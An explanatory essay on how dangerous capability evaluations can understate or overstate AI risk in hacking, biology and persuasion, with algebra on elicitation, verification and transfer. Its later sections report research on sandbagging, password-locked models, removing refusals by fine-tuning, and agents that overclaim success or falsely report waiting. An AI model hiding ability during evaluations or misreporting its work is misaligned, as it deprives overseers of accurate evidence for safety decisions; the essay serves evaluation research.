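# Does Uneven Checkability Make AI Risk Look Smaller or Larger Than It Is, Domain by Domain?

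## What evaluators measure and why some domains are harder to check

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a dangerous virus. Several large AI developers run them before releasing a new model and publish results in system cards, the documents released with the model. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for combining such tests into a single profile of a model, lists among its forerunners a framework by Shevlane and colleagues for evaluating extreme risks. Phuong and colleagues put that framework into practice with tests of hacking, self-proliferation (whether a model can spread copies of itself) and self-reasoning.

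Scores from these tests are not equally good evidence of risk. Suppose a developer gives one model three tests. In the first, the model gets access to a practice computer network with a planted weakness, and a program records whether it breaks in. In the second, it answers several hundred virology questions, and a program compares its choices with an answer key. In the third, it argues about a political question with several hundred volunteers, and researchers survey them before and after. The developer treats each score as evidence about risk, but a score can understate or overstate the danger.

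Much of the answer depends on checkability, meaning how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can establish that a task has succeeded, ideally with a program. The virology quiz is as easy to grade as the hacking test, but the hacking test involves an actual break-in, if only on a practice network. The quiz tests only knowledge about viruses, and the outcome it stands for, making a virus, is not checkable.

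### The vocabulary of testing

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By that definition, an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous, and the danger depends on who is using the model. A virologist with a laboratory and a novice without one can gain very different amounts from the same answer.

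*Elicitation* is the effort evaluators put into bringing out a model's best performance, such as by writing better prompts, providing tools like a web browser, allowing repeated attempts, or training the model further. *Under-elicitation* means that they put in too little, so the score falls below what the same model could reach. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of large developers, bases the amount of effort needed on what a realistic adversary could manage with the time and money available. It also recommends testing a version of the model with reduced safety restrictions, since refusals can lower the score even when the model is capable of the task. It adds that results go out of date because people keep finding better techniques after a release. Developers' own policies tend to be vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier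 Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to "avoid underestimating model capabilities" and gives it half marks because nothing in the promise shows that the developer's effort would match an attacker's. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* goes further and calls for developers to test copies they have specially trained at the dangerous task, which only OpenAI had committed to doing when it was written.

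A *proxy* is an easier test that evaluators use in place of the outcome they care about. They have little choice because, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out, nobody can ethically ask volunteers to develop a biological weapon, carry out a sophisticated cyberattack or run a misinformation campaign to see how well it goes. Some proxies are quite different from the outcome they stand for. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reasoning for one of them. Open-ended scientific creativity might lead a model to threats that are hard to anticipate, but creativity is hard to measure, so OpenAI has the model invent prediction methods in computational biology. It then measures how accurately each method predicts known results and grades the novelty separately. OpenAI calls this "a useful proxy". It may be, but there are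 no known results against which to check creativity itself, as there are for accuracy.

A good proxy needs *validity*, which *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines as how well a tool measures what it claims to measure. A related term, *transfer*, is the share of tested ability that carries over to real conditions, with real people, equipment and obstacles. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that before anyone relies on a proxy, it should predict performance on similar tasks with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning it accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance. That threshold is modest, and the check excludes the dangerous task itself for the same ethical reasons that made the proxy necessary.

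*Uplift* is how much better people do with an AI model than with the internet and other existing resources alone. Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift study to include people working without the model, the model working by itself, and the two together. The model-only condition shows whether the participants contributed anything or simply passed on its output. They express uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

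A U of 1 means the model gave no help. If nobody succeeds without the model but someone succeeds with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny, but in a small trial one lucky participant could produce this result. If a quarter of people succeed unaided, U for the success rate cannot exceed 4, however good the model is.

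In a *rule-out test*, evaluators take a model's failure as a sign that it is not dangerous. In a *rule-in test*, they take its success as a sign that it is. Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, complains that the biology tests of the time worked only as rule-out tests. A model that failed was probably safe, but when a model passed, people still disagreed about whether it was dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a rule-out test in its template policy, the *pre frontier safety framework*. One of the policy's conditions for considering a model safe is that it scores well below human experts, and below the leading models of early 2024, on low-cost benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks).

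For a rule-in test, Righetti imagines a far more demanding study in which non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each would get $50,000, three months and a secure laboratory fitted out like a garage. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. They would have to find the protocol, buy the equipment, get past suppliers' identity checks and pick up *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually gain by practice or from a mentor. He admits that readers could still disagree about whether a 5% success rate would justify drastic action or whether it would take 50%.

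Ruling out a dangerous capability can take many attempts, and the number is easy to calculate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* treats "the model cannot do this" as a statistical hypothesis. Evaluators choose a success rate p₀ that would be worrying, run n independent attempts and count the successes. In the simplest case every attempt fails, which would happen with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ if the model's true success rate were p₀. Pushing this probability below 5% takes 29 attempts if the worrying rate is one in ten, and 299 if it is one in a hundred. A program can grade 299 attempted break-ins unattended, but nobody is going to run 299 attempts at growing a virus for a single model release. The calculation also covers only the prompts and tools that the evaluators used.

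### Three domains compared

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments by how closely they approximate the real harm, and closer assessments take more time and resources. A relative capability assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model the developer already considers safe, and takes days. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model removes a particular obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, and takes a few days to a couple of weeks. A threat simulation has people carry out a large part of an attack with harmless substitutes, often with one group using the model and another working without it. The Frontier Model Forum calls threat simulations "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that developers can run one for every model.

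How near evaluators can get to the real outcome before the cost stops them varies by domain.

| Domain | What success means | Who or what can confirm it | How long that takes | What evaluators usually measure instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | The attacker gains access to, or control of, a system against its owner's wishes | A program that inspects the target machine | Moments for one attempt, days for a set of tests | Hacking exercises on practice machines |
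| Biology | A person produces a working pathogen | Laboratory staff, using a harmless stand-in | Months for a trial with novices | Written questions on virology, fault-finding in laboratory protocols, written plans |
| Persuasion | Many people change what they believe or do, for long enough to matter | The audience, through surveys or observed behaviour, against a comparison group | Up to months for a large study, longer for lasting effects | Opinions that people report just after a conversation or after reading a text |

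Computer security is the easiest of these domains to check, but evaluators use proxies there too. The usual one is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text from a deliberately vulnerable machine. A program can check whether the answer contains the text, which gives the exercise one of the test properties listed in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI testing company Irregular: "being easily resolved into a score." The Forum warns that such exercises capture only limited aspects of real attacks. Confirming that a model broke into the practice machine doesn't show that it would get into a bank's systems.

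In biology the gap between the quick test and the real one is much wider. The headings of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) include sets of questions on protocols, troubleshooting and biorisk knowledge, along with tasks in predicting how proteins behave. These on-screen tests run fast. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that the biosecurity group received access to the model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and a final report on 13 November, and that OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after first giving access. Righetti's three-month experiment would not fit into that time, and neither would any serious trial in a *wet lab*, a laboratory where people handle cells, chemicals and biological samples.

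Testing persuasion requires no dangerous materials, but it is still difficult because researchers have to recruit and pay participants and find a comparison group. A shift in opinion on the day of the experiment may also be gone a month later. The CSIS primer adds that a model can write any amount of propaganda, but political influence also requires an audience, which the model doesn't supply. Developers also give persuasion less attention. The Forum lists weapons, hacking and autonomous AI research as the usual subjects, and says that some companies also examine deception.

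Checkability affects what models learn as well as what evaluators can see, which complicates any comparison across the rows. Musheno notes that training disproportionately improves skills that are easy to validate, such as coding. A model that looks stronger at hacking than at laboratory work may therefore really be stronger at hacking.

### Two opposing claims

Measured risk may be too low, the argument goes, because a score records only what evaluators managed to get out of a model and is therefore a lower bound on its ability. If a program can grade every attempt, evaluators can try thousands of prompts and tools and keep whatever works, but if each attempt needs a laboratory or an audience, they try a few and stop. By this reasoning, hard-to-check domains have the most undetected ability, which an attacker with more patience or next year's tools could find.

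Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that no principled method exists for telling whether evaluators have fully elicited a capability, so a failed test is not, by itself, strong evidence of inability. If they are right, tests meant to rule out a capability are open to doubt, including the ones Righetti finds reassuring. They make an exception for misuse by humans, where evaluators need only elicit more from the model than attackers can. Their argument concerns evaluations in general. It is plausible that the problem is worst where checking is expensive, but that claim needs its own evidence.

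The argument that measured risk is too high rests on evaluators' use of proxies. When evaluators cannot observe the harmful outcome, they use questions with an answer key, and may credit a high-scoring model with an ability that nobody has observed. Making a virus takes hands-on skill, equipment, materials and repeated failed attempts, and persuading a population takes an audience that is paying attention. Question-and-answer tests measure none of these. A model can therefore reach expert scores in a hard-to-check domain while adding little to what a real attacker could do.

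Ho and Berg (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, set out this case for biology. It rests mainly on tacit knowledge and access to infrastructure. They accept it only in part, arguing that some tacit knowledge can be put into words and tested in writing, and that many people already have access to a laboratory. They consider a low score on the usual benchmarks reassuring but a high score highly ambiguous, so the danger remains possible.

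A score can understate what a model can do and still overstate how much of that ability carries over outside the test. The two claims need different evidence. If scores are too low, extra elicitation should raise them, and raise them more where checking is hard. People with access to a high-scoring model should do not much better on physical or social tasks than people without it if scores are too high.

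### Why a framework needs a yes or a no

The direction of the error matters more because developers use scores to make safety decisions as well as to rank models. They do this through *frontier safety frameworks*, published policies that link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. A *threshold* is the level at which such a policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies and lists capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment among their shared components. Developers usually define the thresholds in words. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the Critical level for cybersecurity describes a model that can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Somebody has to turn percentages and expert opinions into a yes-or-no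 verdict on whether a model fits that description, because the developer must either release the model or hold it back, and either put a costly safeguard in place or go without. The Forum describes designated officials who make this "go/no-go" choice and take formal responsibility for the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model needs at each stage, from research to use by employees to public release. Evaluators may report that they cannot rule a capability out, as developers have done in several cases, but the developer must still treat that answer as a yes or a no when applying the framework. A moderate bias in the score can determine whether the developer adds safeguards when a model is close to a threshold, but it makes no difference when the model is far from one.

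## How poor checkability can push a score down or up

When testers don't elicit a model's full ability, its score falls below the best result it could reach. Its effect in real conditions also falls below that result when test performance doesn't fully carry over. The score understates the real effect if the first gap is larger and overstates it if the second is larger.

### A simple calculation with both errors

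Two lines of algebra make this easier to see. They are only an illustration, and nobody has fitted them to data.

M = C × e + g

R = C × t

A model's full ability, C, is the share of test tasks it would complete with the best possible elicitation. Evaluators bring out a share e of that ability, and lenient grading adds false credit g, so they report a score of M = eC + g. R is the share of comparable attempts that would succeed in real conditions, and transfer, t, is R/C. The score overstates the real success rate when e + g/C is greater than t.

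Suppose C is 0.6, e is 0.5 and g is 0.05. The evaluators miss half of what the model can do and report a score of 0.35. If only a fifth of the ability carries over to real conditions (t = 0.2), R is 0.12 and the score is almost three times too high. If nine tenths carries over (t = 0.9), R is 0.54 and the score is about a third too low, even though the evaluators missed the same amount in both cases. The score goes from too high to too low when t passes about 0.58, and the evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether t is above or below that value.

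If better prompts raise a score, e was therefore below 1, but this doesn't show that the old score understated the danger. If novices in a trial gain little from a high-scoring model, t is low for those novices, but the trial doesn't show how much ability the evaluators missed. Evaluations for chemical and biological weapons mostly test individual tools rather than whole workflows, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise calls it "unclear whether these evaluations under- or overestimate risk".

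The algebra leaves out a lot. It puts a quiz score and a laboratory result on one scale, which is a generous assumption. It also treats e and t as unrelated, although ability that appears only after elaborate prompting may also be the first to disappear in practice. Transfer could even exceed 1 because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, real conditions may allow approaches that a narrow test rules out.

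R is also a success rate, not an amount of harm. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) breaks the risk from persuasion into how often a hazardous situation arises, how effective the persuasion is, and how much damage follows. An experiment can measure effectiveness directly, but frequency and damage are hard to measure, so the paper uses experts' estimates for them.

### What a checker adds to repeated attempts

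Poor checkability lowers e mainly by making it harder to find a good answer among a model's attempts. Suppose a model completes a task on 10% of attempts, and the evaluators let it try 20 times. If a program can recognise a success, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one, the evaluators have to pick one of the 20 at random, and the same model's chance of success stays at 10%.

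Evaluators in hard-to-check domains usually rely on an imperfect judge, such as a busy expert or another language model. Suppose 10 out of 100 attempts are right, and the judge accepts 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. It then accepts 7 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so only 28% of the accepted answers are right. Running more attempts makes the judge more likely to accept at least one answer, but an accepted answer still has only a 28% chance of being right.

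Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) demonstrated this ceiling with programming exercises in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They took solutions that had passed a benchmark's original, thin tests and ran them through much more thorough ones. Weaker models had more solutions that passed the thin tests but failed the thorough ones. Some of these models could not match a stronger model's single attempt even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalized accepting a wrong solution, the best number of attempts was often below 10. The models they tested are now old, but the ceiling comes from the checker's errors, so it would apply to a new model too.

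Accepting wrong answers does far more damage to a search than rejecting right ones. If the judge above still rejected 30% of right answers but never accepted a wrong one, 20 attempts would succeed 77% of the time, not far below the 88% with a perfect checker. The damage also grows as tasks get harder. If a model succeeded on only 1% of attempts, about 3% of the answers the original judge accepted would be right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning, where the share of wrong answers among those accepted rose with the number of attempts a problem needed. Language models acting as judges underestimated the problem. The effect of difficulty is bad for dangerous capability evaluations, because a model would rarely complete the tasks of most concern.

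An unreliable judge can make a score too high or too low, depending on how evaluators use it. If they report the share of attempts the judge accepts, they will overstate the model's ability, reporting 25% for a model that succeeds 10% of the time. If they use the judge only to choose which answer a laboratory tests, they will understate what the model can do, because that answer will be right about 28% of the time, compared with 88% if a perfect checker had chosen it.

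The benefit of a good checker is less certain than the 88% suggests, because that figure assumes each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success. A model might instead always solve a tenth of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case 20 attempts would be no better than one. METR's data partly fit that pattern. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs at a task were all successes or all failures, against about 60% if the runs had been independent. But *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports evidence that a good checker would help. For many of its mathematics problems, the right answer appeared among 10,000 sampled answers but was rare. Choosing the most common answer often missed it, but a perfect checker would have found it.

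### Untrained, unelicited and unrecognised ability

When a model scores badly in a hard-to-check domain, it may lack the ability because nobody could train the model in it. It may also have the ability, but the evaluators failed to elicit it. Or it may have succeeded without the grader noticing. Discussions of hidden ability often fail to distinguish these cases, but the low score is correct if the model lacks the ability.

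A lack of training is a plausible explanation because developers now improve their models with reinforcement learning, which requires some way of computing a reward. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. In his account, a task is more verifiable when everyone agrees on the answers and when checks are fast, can be run in bulk, add little noise and can rank good answers against better ones. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, writes that a model can practise a task if it can start again after a failure, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. Performance on other tasks, he argues, has to improve through weaker methods such as imitation, or through generalisation from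 the tasks the model did practise.

A task can have a definite answer and still be hard to check. Toner's example, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, is whether a certain reaction will produce a certain substance. The answer is yes or no, but finding it takes an experiment. A poem that must satisfy a list of constraints has no single right answer, but checking whether it meets them is easy. By this standard, much of practical biology is poorly suited to automatic training, although its facts are objective. Even a perfect checker may not be enough for training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that successes may be so rare under automatic checking that the main difficulty becomes finding any to reward.

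Practice on checkable tasks could still improve performance elsewhere, and Toner leaves open how far this goes. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training small models on different questions and with different kinds of reward, but otherwise by the same method. One base model won 4% of comparisons on a benchmark of open-ended conversation. It won 30% after training on mathematics with a program checking the answers, 35% after training on a broader set of questions with known answers, and 61% after training on ordinary chat with rewards from a second model that had learned human preferences. On a standard mathematics test, the chat-trained and mathematics-trained versions both scored between 79% and 80%.

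So the improvement did spread from checkable tasks to open-ended ones, but it was much smaller than the improvement from direct practice. The chat result also shows that a model can be trained on a task without an answer key if a learned judge is good enough. It is hard to say how much of this applies to dangerous capabilities, because a language model graded the conversations, and writing a reply that such a judge prefers has little in common with growing a virus. Still, the experiment makes it risky to infer hidden ability from uneven scores, since the weaker score may only reflect less practice.

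The quantity e describes unelicited ability. The model might refuse, misread the required format or submit its first draft with most of its time left. Evaluators can fix some of these problems without knowing the right answer, but this is harder when the fix involves training the model to give the best answers it can. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried a range of methods that use either no answer key or a key only for easier questions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

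The researchers made the data more like real problems. In one experiment, each mathematics question came with two solutions, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Some methods then identified the solution the character agreed with instead of the correct one. In another, the researchers trained detectors of malicious code on examples that were nearly all harmless. No method did reliably well on any of the challenges. Without an answer key, evaluators might not notice such a failure and could report a poor result as the model's best. The tasks were true-or-false judgements by fairly small models, so the result is better evidence that a dependable method is lacking than of how much ability evaluators miss in practice.

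*Unrecognised* success is a grading error. For example, a grader might mark a model's workable laboratory method wrong because it differs from the one in the answer key. *Large Language Monkeys* reports that even software tests reject some correct code and pass some bad code. In the algebra above, a grader who is too strict makes g negative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that changing the scoring rule changes the measured rate without changing the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is really a claim about a testing configuration.

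Evaluators can partly separate these explanations. Having experts regrade the model's saved answers should reveal any successes the first grader missed. Rerunning the test with better tools or further training should raise the score if the model has unelicited ability. If neither changes the result much, the model more likely lacks the ability, though Barnett and Thiergart would say that this still isn't proof. An untrained ability matters for forecasting because a developer may find a way to reward it when training a new model next year, but today's score would still be accurate for today's model.

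### Whether an attacker can find what the evaluators missed

Scores may be too low because evaluators miss ability when they cannot check enough attempts, but an attacker has to check attempts too. The formula for R left this out by treating all of the model's ability as available to the attacker. A more realistic version is R = C × a × t, where a is the share of the ability that the attacker brings out.

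In the earlier example with high transfer, the score of 0.35 was well below the real success rate of 0.54. If the attacker elicits no more than the evaluators did (a = 0.5), the real success rate drops to 0.27 and the score is too high. The half of the model's ability that the evaluators missed is hidden from the attacker too. When a is no larger than e, the score can understate the risk from that attacker only if the grading is too strict or the test is harder than the real task.

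Whether a is larger than e depends partly on access. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators, unlike outsiders, may have permission to train the model further and access to versions without safety training. That advantage disappears if the developer releases the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or somebody steals them. In a policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, one developer concedes that others may put significantly more effort into elicitation than it puts into assessing risk. But more effort helps little without a way to check the results. An attacker with 10,000 candidate answers and the unreliable judge from the earlier example would still be wrong 72% of the time.

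Laboratory feedback is slow and expensive, and a failure is ambiguous because the instructions may have been wrong or the person may have carried them out badly. A lone novice is less able to check a model's advice than evaluators who can call on virologists and use a harmless stand-in. A state programme with its own laboratories might check the advice better than the evaluators could, especially if the evaluators had only a few weeks before a release, but such a programme also needs the model least. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that sophisticated actors may find it easier to pursue their goals directly, as long as models don't greatly exceed human ability or make attacks possible on a new scale.

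Propagandists may have better feedback than evaluators do. One limit on AI development proposed in Cotra and Narayanan's conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, is that developers must wait for real-world data and people may be reluctant to serve as guinea pigs. Someone running an influence campaign can publish thousands of messages without asking permission and see within a day which ones people share. But shares are only a proxy for persuasion, because people can share a message without believing it, and without a comparison group the propagandist cannot tell whether anyone changed their mind. The propagandist would be searching efficiently for messages that attract attention, which may not be the ones that persuade.

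An attacker finds out almost at once whether an attempt on a target computer worked. Evaluators get equally good feedback from a practice machine, and they can reset it after every failure, whereas a failed attack on a real company may alert its defenders. Both attackers and evaluators can rehearse on a copy of the target's software. The missing-checker argument is therefore weakest for computer security, where any remaining advantage for the attacker would have to come from more money, more time or knowledge of a particular target.

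Comparing checkers isn't enough to judge every kind of hidden ability. If a model scored badly because it refused, an attacker who gets around the refusal can see without a laboratory that it has started answering. A later developer could also raise a model's biology performance while testing only on software. Toner suggests that models learned to notice mistakes and break problems into parts largely from mathematics and code, and these habits should help with a laboratory plan too. Finally, Barnett and Thiergart worry that models acting on their own might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit, or might have failed the tests deliberately.

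These reasons suggest that hidden ability could matter where it exists, but they do not show whether a particular model has any. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risk, says that evaluation gaps create uncertainty and "do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists". A developer may reasonably respond to that uncertainty with caution, but a poor test is not itself evidence that the model is dangerous.

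### Whether long tasks defeat a capable model

The argument that scores are too high relies on transfer being low. People often expect low transfer because a real attack has many steps. If a project has 20 steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, all 20 succeed only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). An evaluator who tests the steps one at a time would see high scores, even though the whole project usually fails.

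That calculation assumes that any failure is final. If the person notices every failed step and retries it once, with the same 90% chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole project 82% of the time. If they notice only half of the failures, the project succeeds 32% of the time. The 12% therefore depends heavily on whether the person or the model can check progress. Poor checkability lowers transfer for this reason, and it also lowers the share of ability that evaluators bring out. A hacker usually knows that a step has failed, but a novice at a bench may carry on for weeks with a sample ruined at the start.

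AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, have often been poor at this kind of checking. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. In 72% of them, evidence against the mistaken belief had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague where some files were. The agent renamed its own account after the colleague, sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A language model annotated the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents notice a mistake and recover.

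*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared 16 models on clean tasks and on matching tasks with added hazards, such as faults and planted instructions. The share of runs in which a model overclaimed its success rose from 27% on the clean tasks to 61% when several hazards occurred together. The six models with the fewest false claims on the clean tasks had the six largest increases. Scores from clean tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how models behave in harder conditions, or even to how they rank there.

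It is unclear how quickly AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord tentatively proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a human. A model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would then succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long, or 20 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR study whose data he used, found a larger gap. The tasks that models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. If he is right, multiplying the success rates of short tasks underestimates success on long ones.

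Zhao shows that the curve of success against task length cannot support that conclusion. Pooling tasks that a model nearly always fails with tasks that it rarely fails can make the risk of failure appear to decline over time, even if it is constant or rising within every task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Under assumptions that the data cannot verify, Zhao finds evidence against a constant or declining risk for five leading models in one METR release, but in a later release the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. It is therefore still unclear whether the 20-step calculation is too pessimistic for software tasks, and applying it to laboratory work adds further uncertainty.

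A long chain of steps keeps the overall success rate low, but it also compounds small improvements that apply to every step. Suppose a novice working alone succeeds at each of the 20 steps 90% of the time, and a model's advice raises this to 95%. The novice's chance of finishing rises from 12% to 36%, about a threefold uplift. An evaluator who tested only one step would see an improvement of five percentage points and might well dismiss it.

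## Experiments that try to draw out hidden ability

Evaluators usually can't tell how much ability they have missed, because they don't know how well the model could have done. Researchers get around this by building a model whose hidden ability they already know and then trying to recover that ability.

### Models that need a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. The score with the password measures what the model can do, and the score without it is what an ordinary evaluator would see. The researchers then tried to close the gap by training the models further without the password. Their main tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and explaining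 what was wrong with a piece of code.

On tasks with long answers, training on a single correct worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Training on examples from one topic also tended to improve performance on other topics, even when each topic had its own password.

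Poor examples worked less well. When the researchers used examples from Llama 7B, an older model that was often wrong, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own level with the password. Adding more examples didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, in which the company drew out weapons-related and hacking abilities by training on examples from an earlier version of Claude.

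In another set of experiments, the models received a verdict on each of their own answers but no examples. In the simplest version, a model answered 640 problems, a program picked out the 64 best answers, and the model trained on those before starting again. This method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faulty code. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model's visible answers were so bad that the program found few correct ones to reward.

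A full run of 50 rounds needed 32,000 verdicts. At ten minutes each, an expert would need more than 5,300 hours to give them all, so evaluators without an automatic grader can't realistically use this method. They may still be able to use examples, since an expert who knows how to do a task can write one good answer in an afternoon. The lack of a grader is a much bigger obstacle when nobody can demonstrate the task well, which could happen if the model is better at it than its human teachers.

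These results are from small models that are now old. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the models to do the tasks well before locking them, so the skill may have been easier to recover than a naturally hidden one. In a toy version of the experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that models of this kind can regain their skill after training on unrelated material, so recovering it is weak evidence that a method would work on skills that are harder to recover.

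### Investigators who did not know the answer

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that each of their models was hiding something, but a real evaluator wouldn't know this. Taylor, Black and colleagues set up a more realistic test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). *Sandbagging* means concealing true ability during an evaluation. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

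The investigators spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) similarly reports that detectors that read internal activity vary in performance between models and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

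One of the honest models was a small, weak model padded with extra layers that did nothing. The investigators expected it to be more capable than it was, and they found many of its ordinary mistakes suspicious. Evaluators who expect hidden ability in biology could make the same error with a model that is bad at biology.

Recovering the hidden ability was much easier than detecting it. Training both sandbagging models on one correct answer to a test question, written by a stronger model, fully restored their performance on that test. Taylor and colleagues say this agrees with *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), another study of password-locked models, where training on a few examples also worked. But training models only to stop refusing, which had recovered hidden ability in the earlier study, made scores worse in the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues suggest that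 earlier researchers had often used training material much closer to the test.

Training gains did not reliably measure how much ability a model had been hiding. On hacking exercises, training on one example raised a sandbagging model's score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. Some honest models improved too, including one that gained 10 points on difficult science questions. So evaluators can miss ability even when the answers are easy to check and the model isn't hiding anything, though some of the gain may be new learning.

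Training on one task didn't always help with another. One of the sandbagging models underperformed on many tests, and training it on an example from the science questions raised its hacking score by 17 points. The other underperformed only on hacking, and training it on an example from a set of reasoning problems raised its score on those problems by 7 points but didn't improve its hacking score. Evaluators who can't produce examples or judge answers in a hard-to-check domain might have to train on checkable tasks and hope that the improvement spreads to that domain. Taylor and colleagues tested only tasks with clear correct answers, so they couldn't see how often this would work for open-ended ones.

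### Training one model for biology and for hacking

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how dangerous a real model could become in the hands of a capable attacker, whereas password experiments test how well researchers can recover a skill they hid themselves. OpenAI researchers gave gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company was about to publish, extra training in biology and, separately, in computer security. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They also made a version that no longer refused dangerous requests.

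| | Biology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|
| Main training material | Question sets, browsing tasks and laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes | 264 capture-the-flag exercises |
| What identifies a correct answer | Mostly an answer known in advance | The hidden text in the exercise |
| Refusals before the extra training | Always on one long-form test, rarely on the others | Never |
| Value of web browsing | One of the main sources of improvement | Useful in 4% of attempts |
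| Result of the extra training | Large gains on several tests, but still below experts at finding faults in protocols | A small gain on professional-level exercises, within the margin of error |

The model's performance improved much more in biology than in hacking, as we would expect if the argument about hidden ability were right. But Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing and to its use of the web. Evaluators can notice refusals and give a model a browser without a biology laboratory. The model originally scored zero on the long-form test because it refused every question, so that score was almost no evidence of how much biology it knew. It then scored above the approximate expert score of 20%.

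The study also didn't cover the parts of biology that are hardest to check. Its biology tests were all on a screen, with known answers or a marking scheme. For the protocol training, the researchers had another model, o3, insert mistakes into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them. Since they knew what o3 had changed, they could check the answers without running any experiments. This lets a program grade a laboratory skill, but only for the kinds of mistake that o3 inserted, and gpt-oss still fell short of experts.

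The hacking result could mean that gpt-oss had little hidden ability left to find. Wallace and colleagues point out that it mostly failed at using tools and completing long tasks, which it had already been trained extensively to do. That would fit the idea that developers have already drawn out more ability where programs can grade the work, but it would also fit a model that had reached its limit. On the larger practice networks, gpt-oss and the stronger o3 both scored zero unless they received hints. Other ways of improving the hacking score, including having the model choose among several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points.

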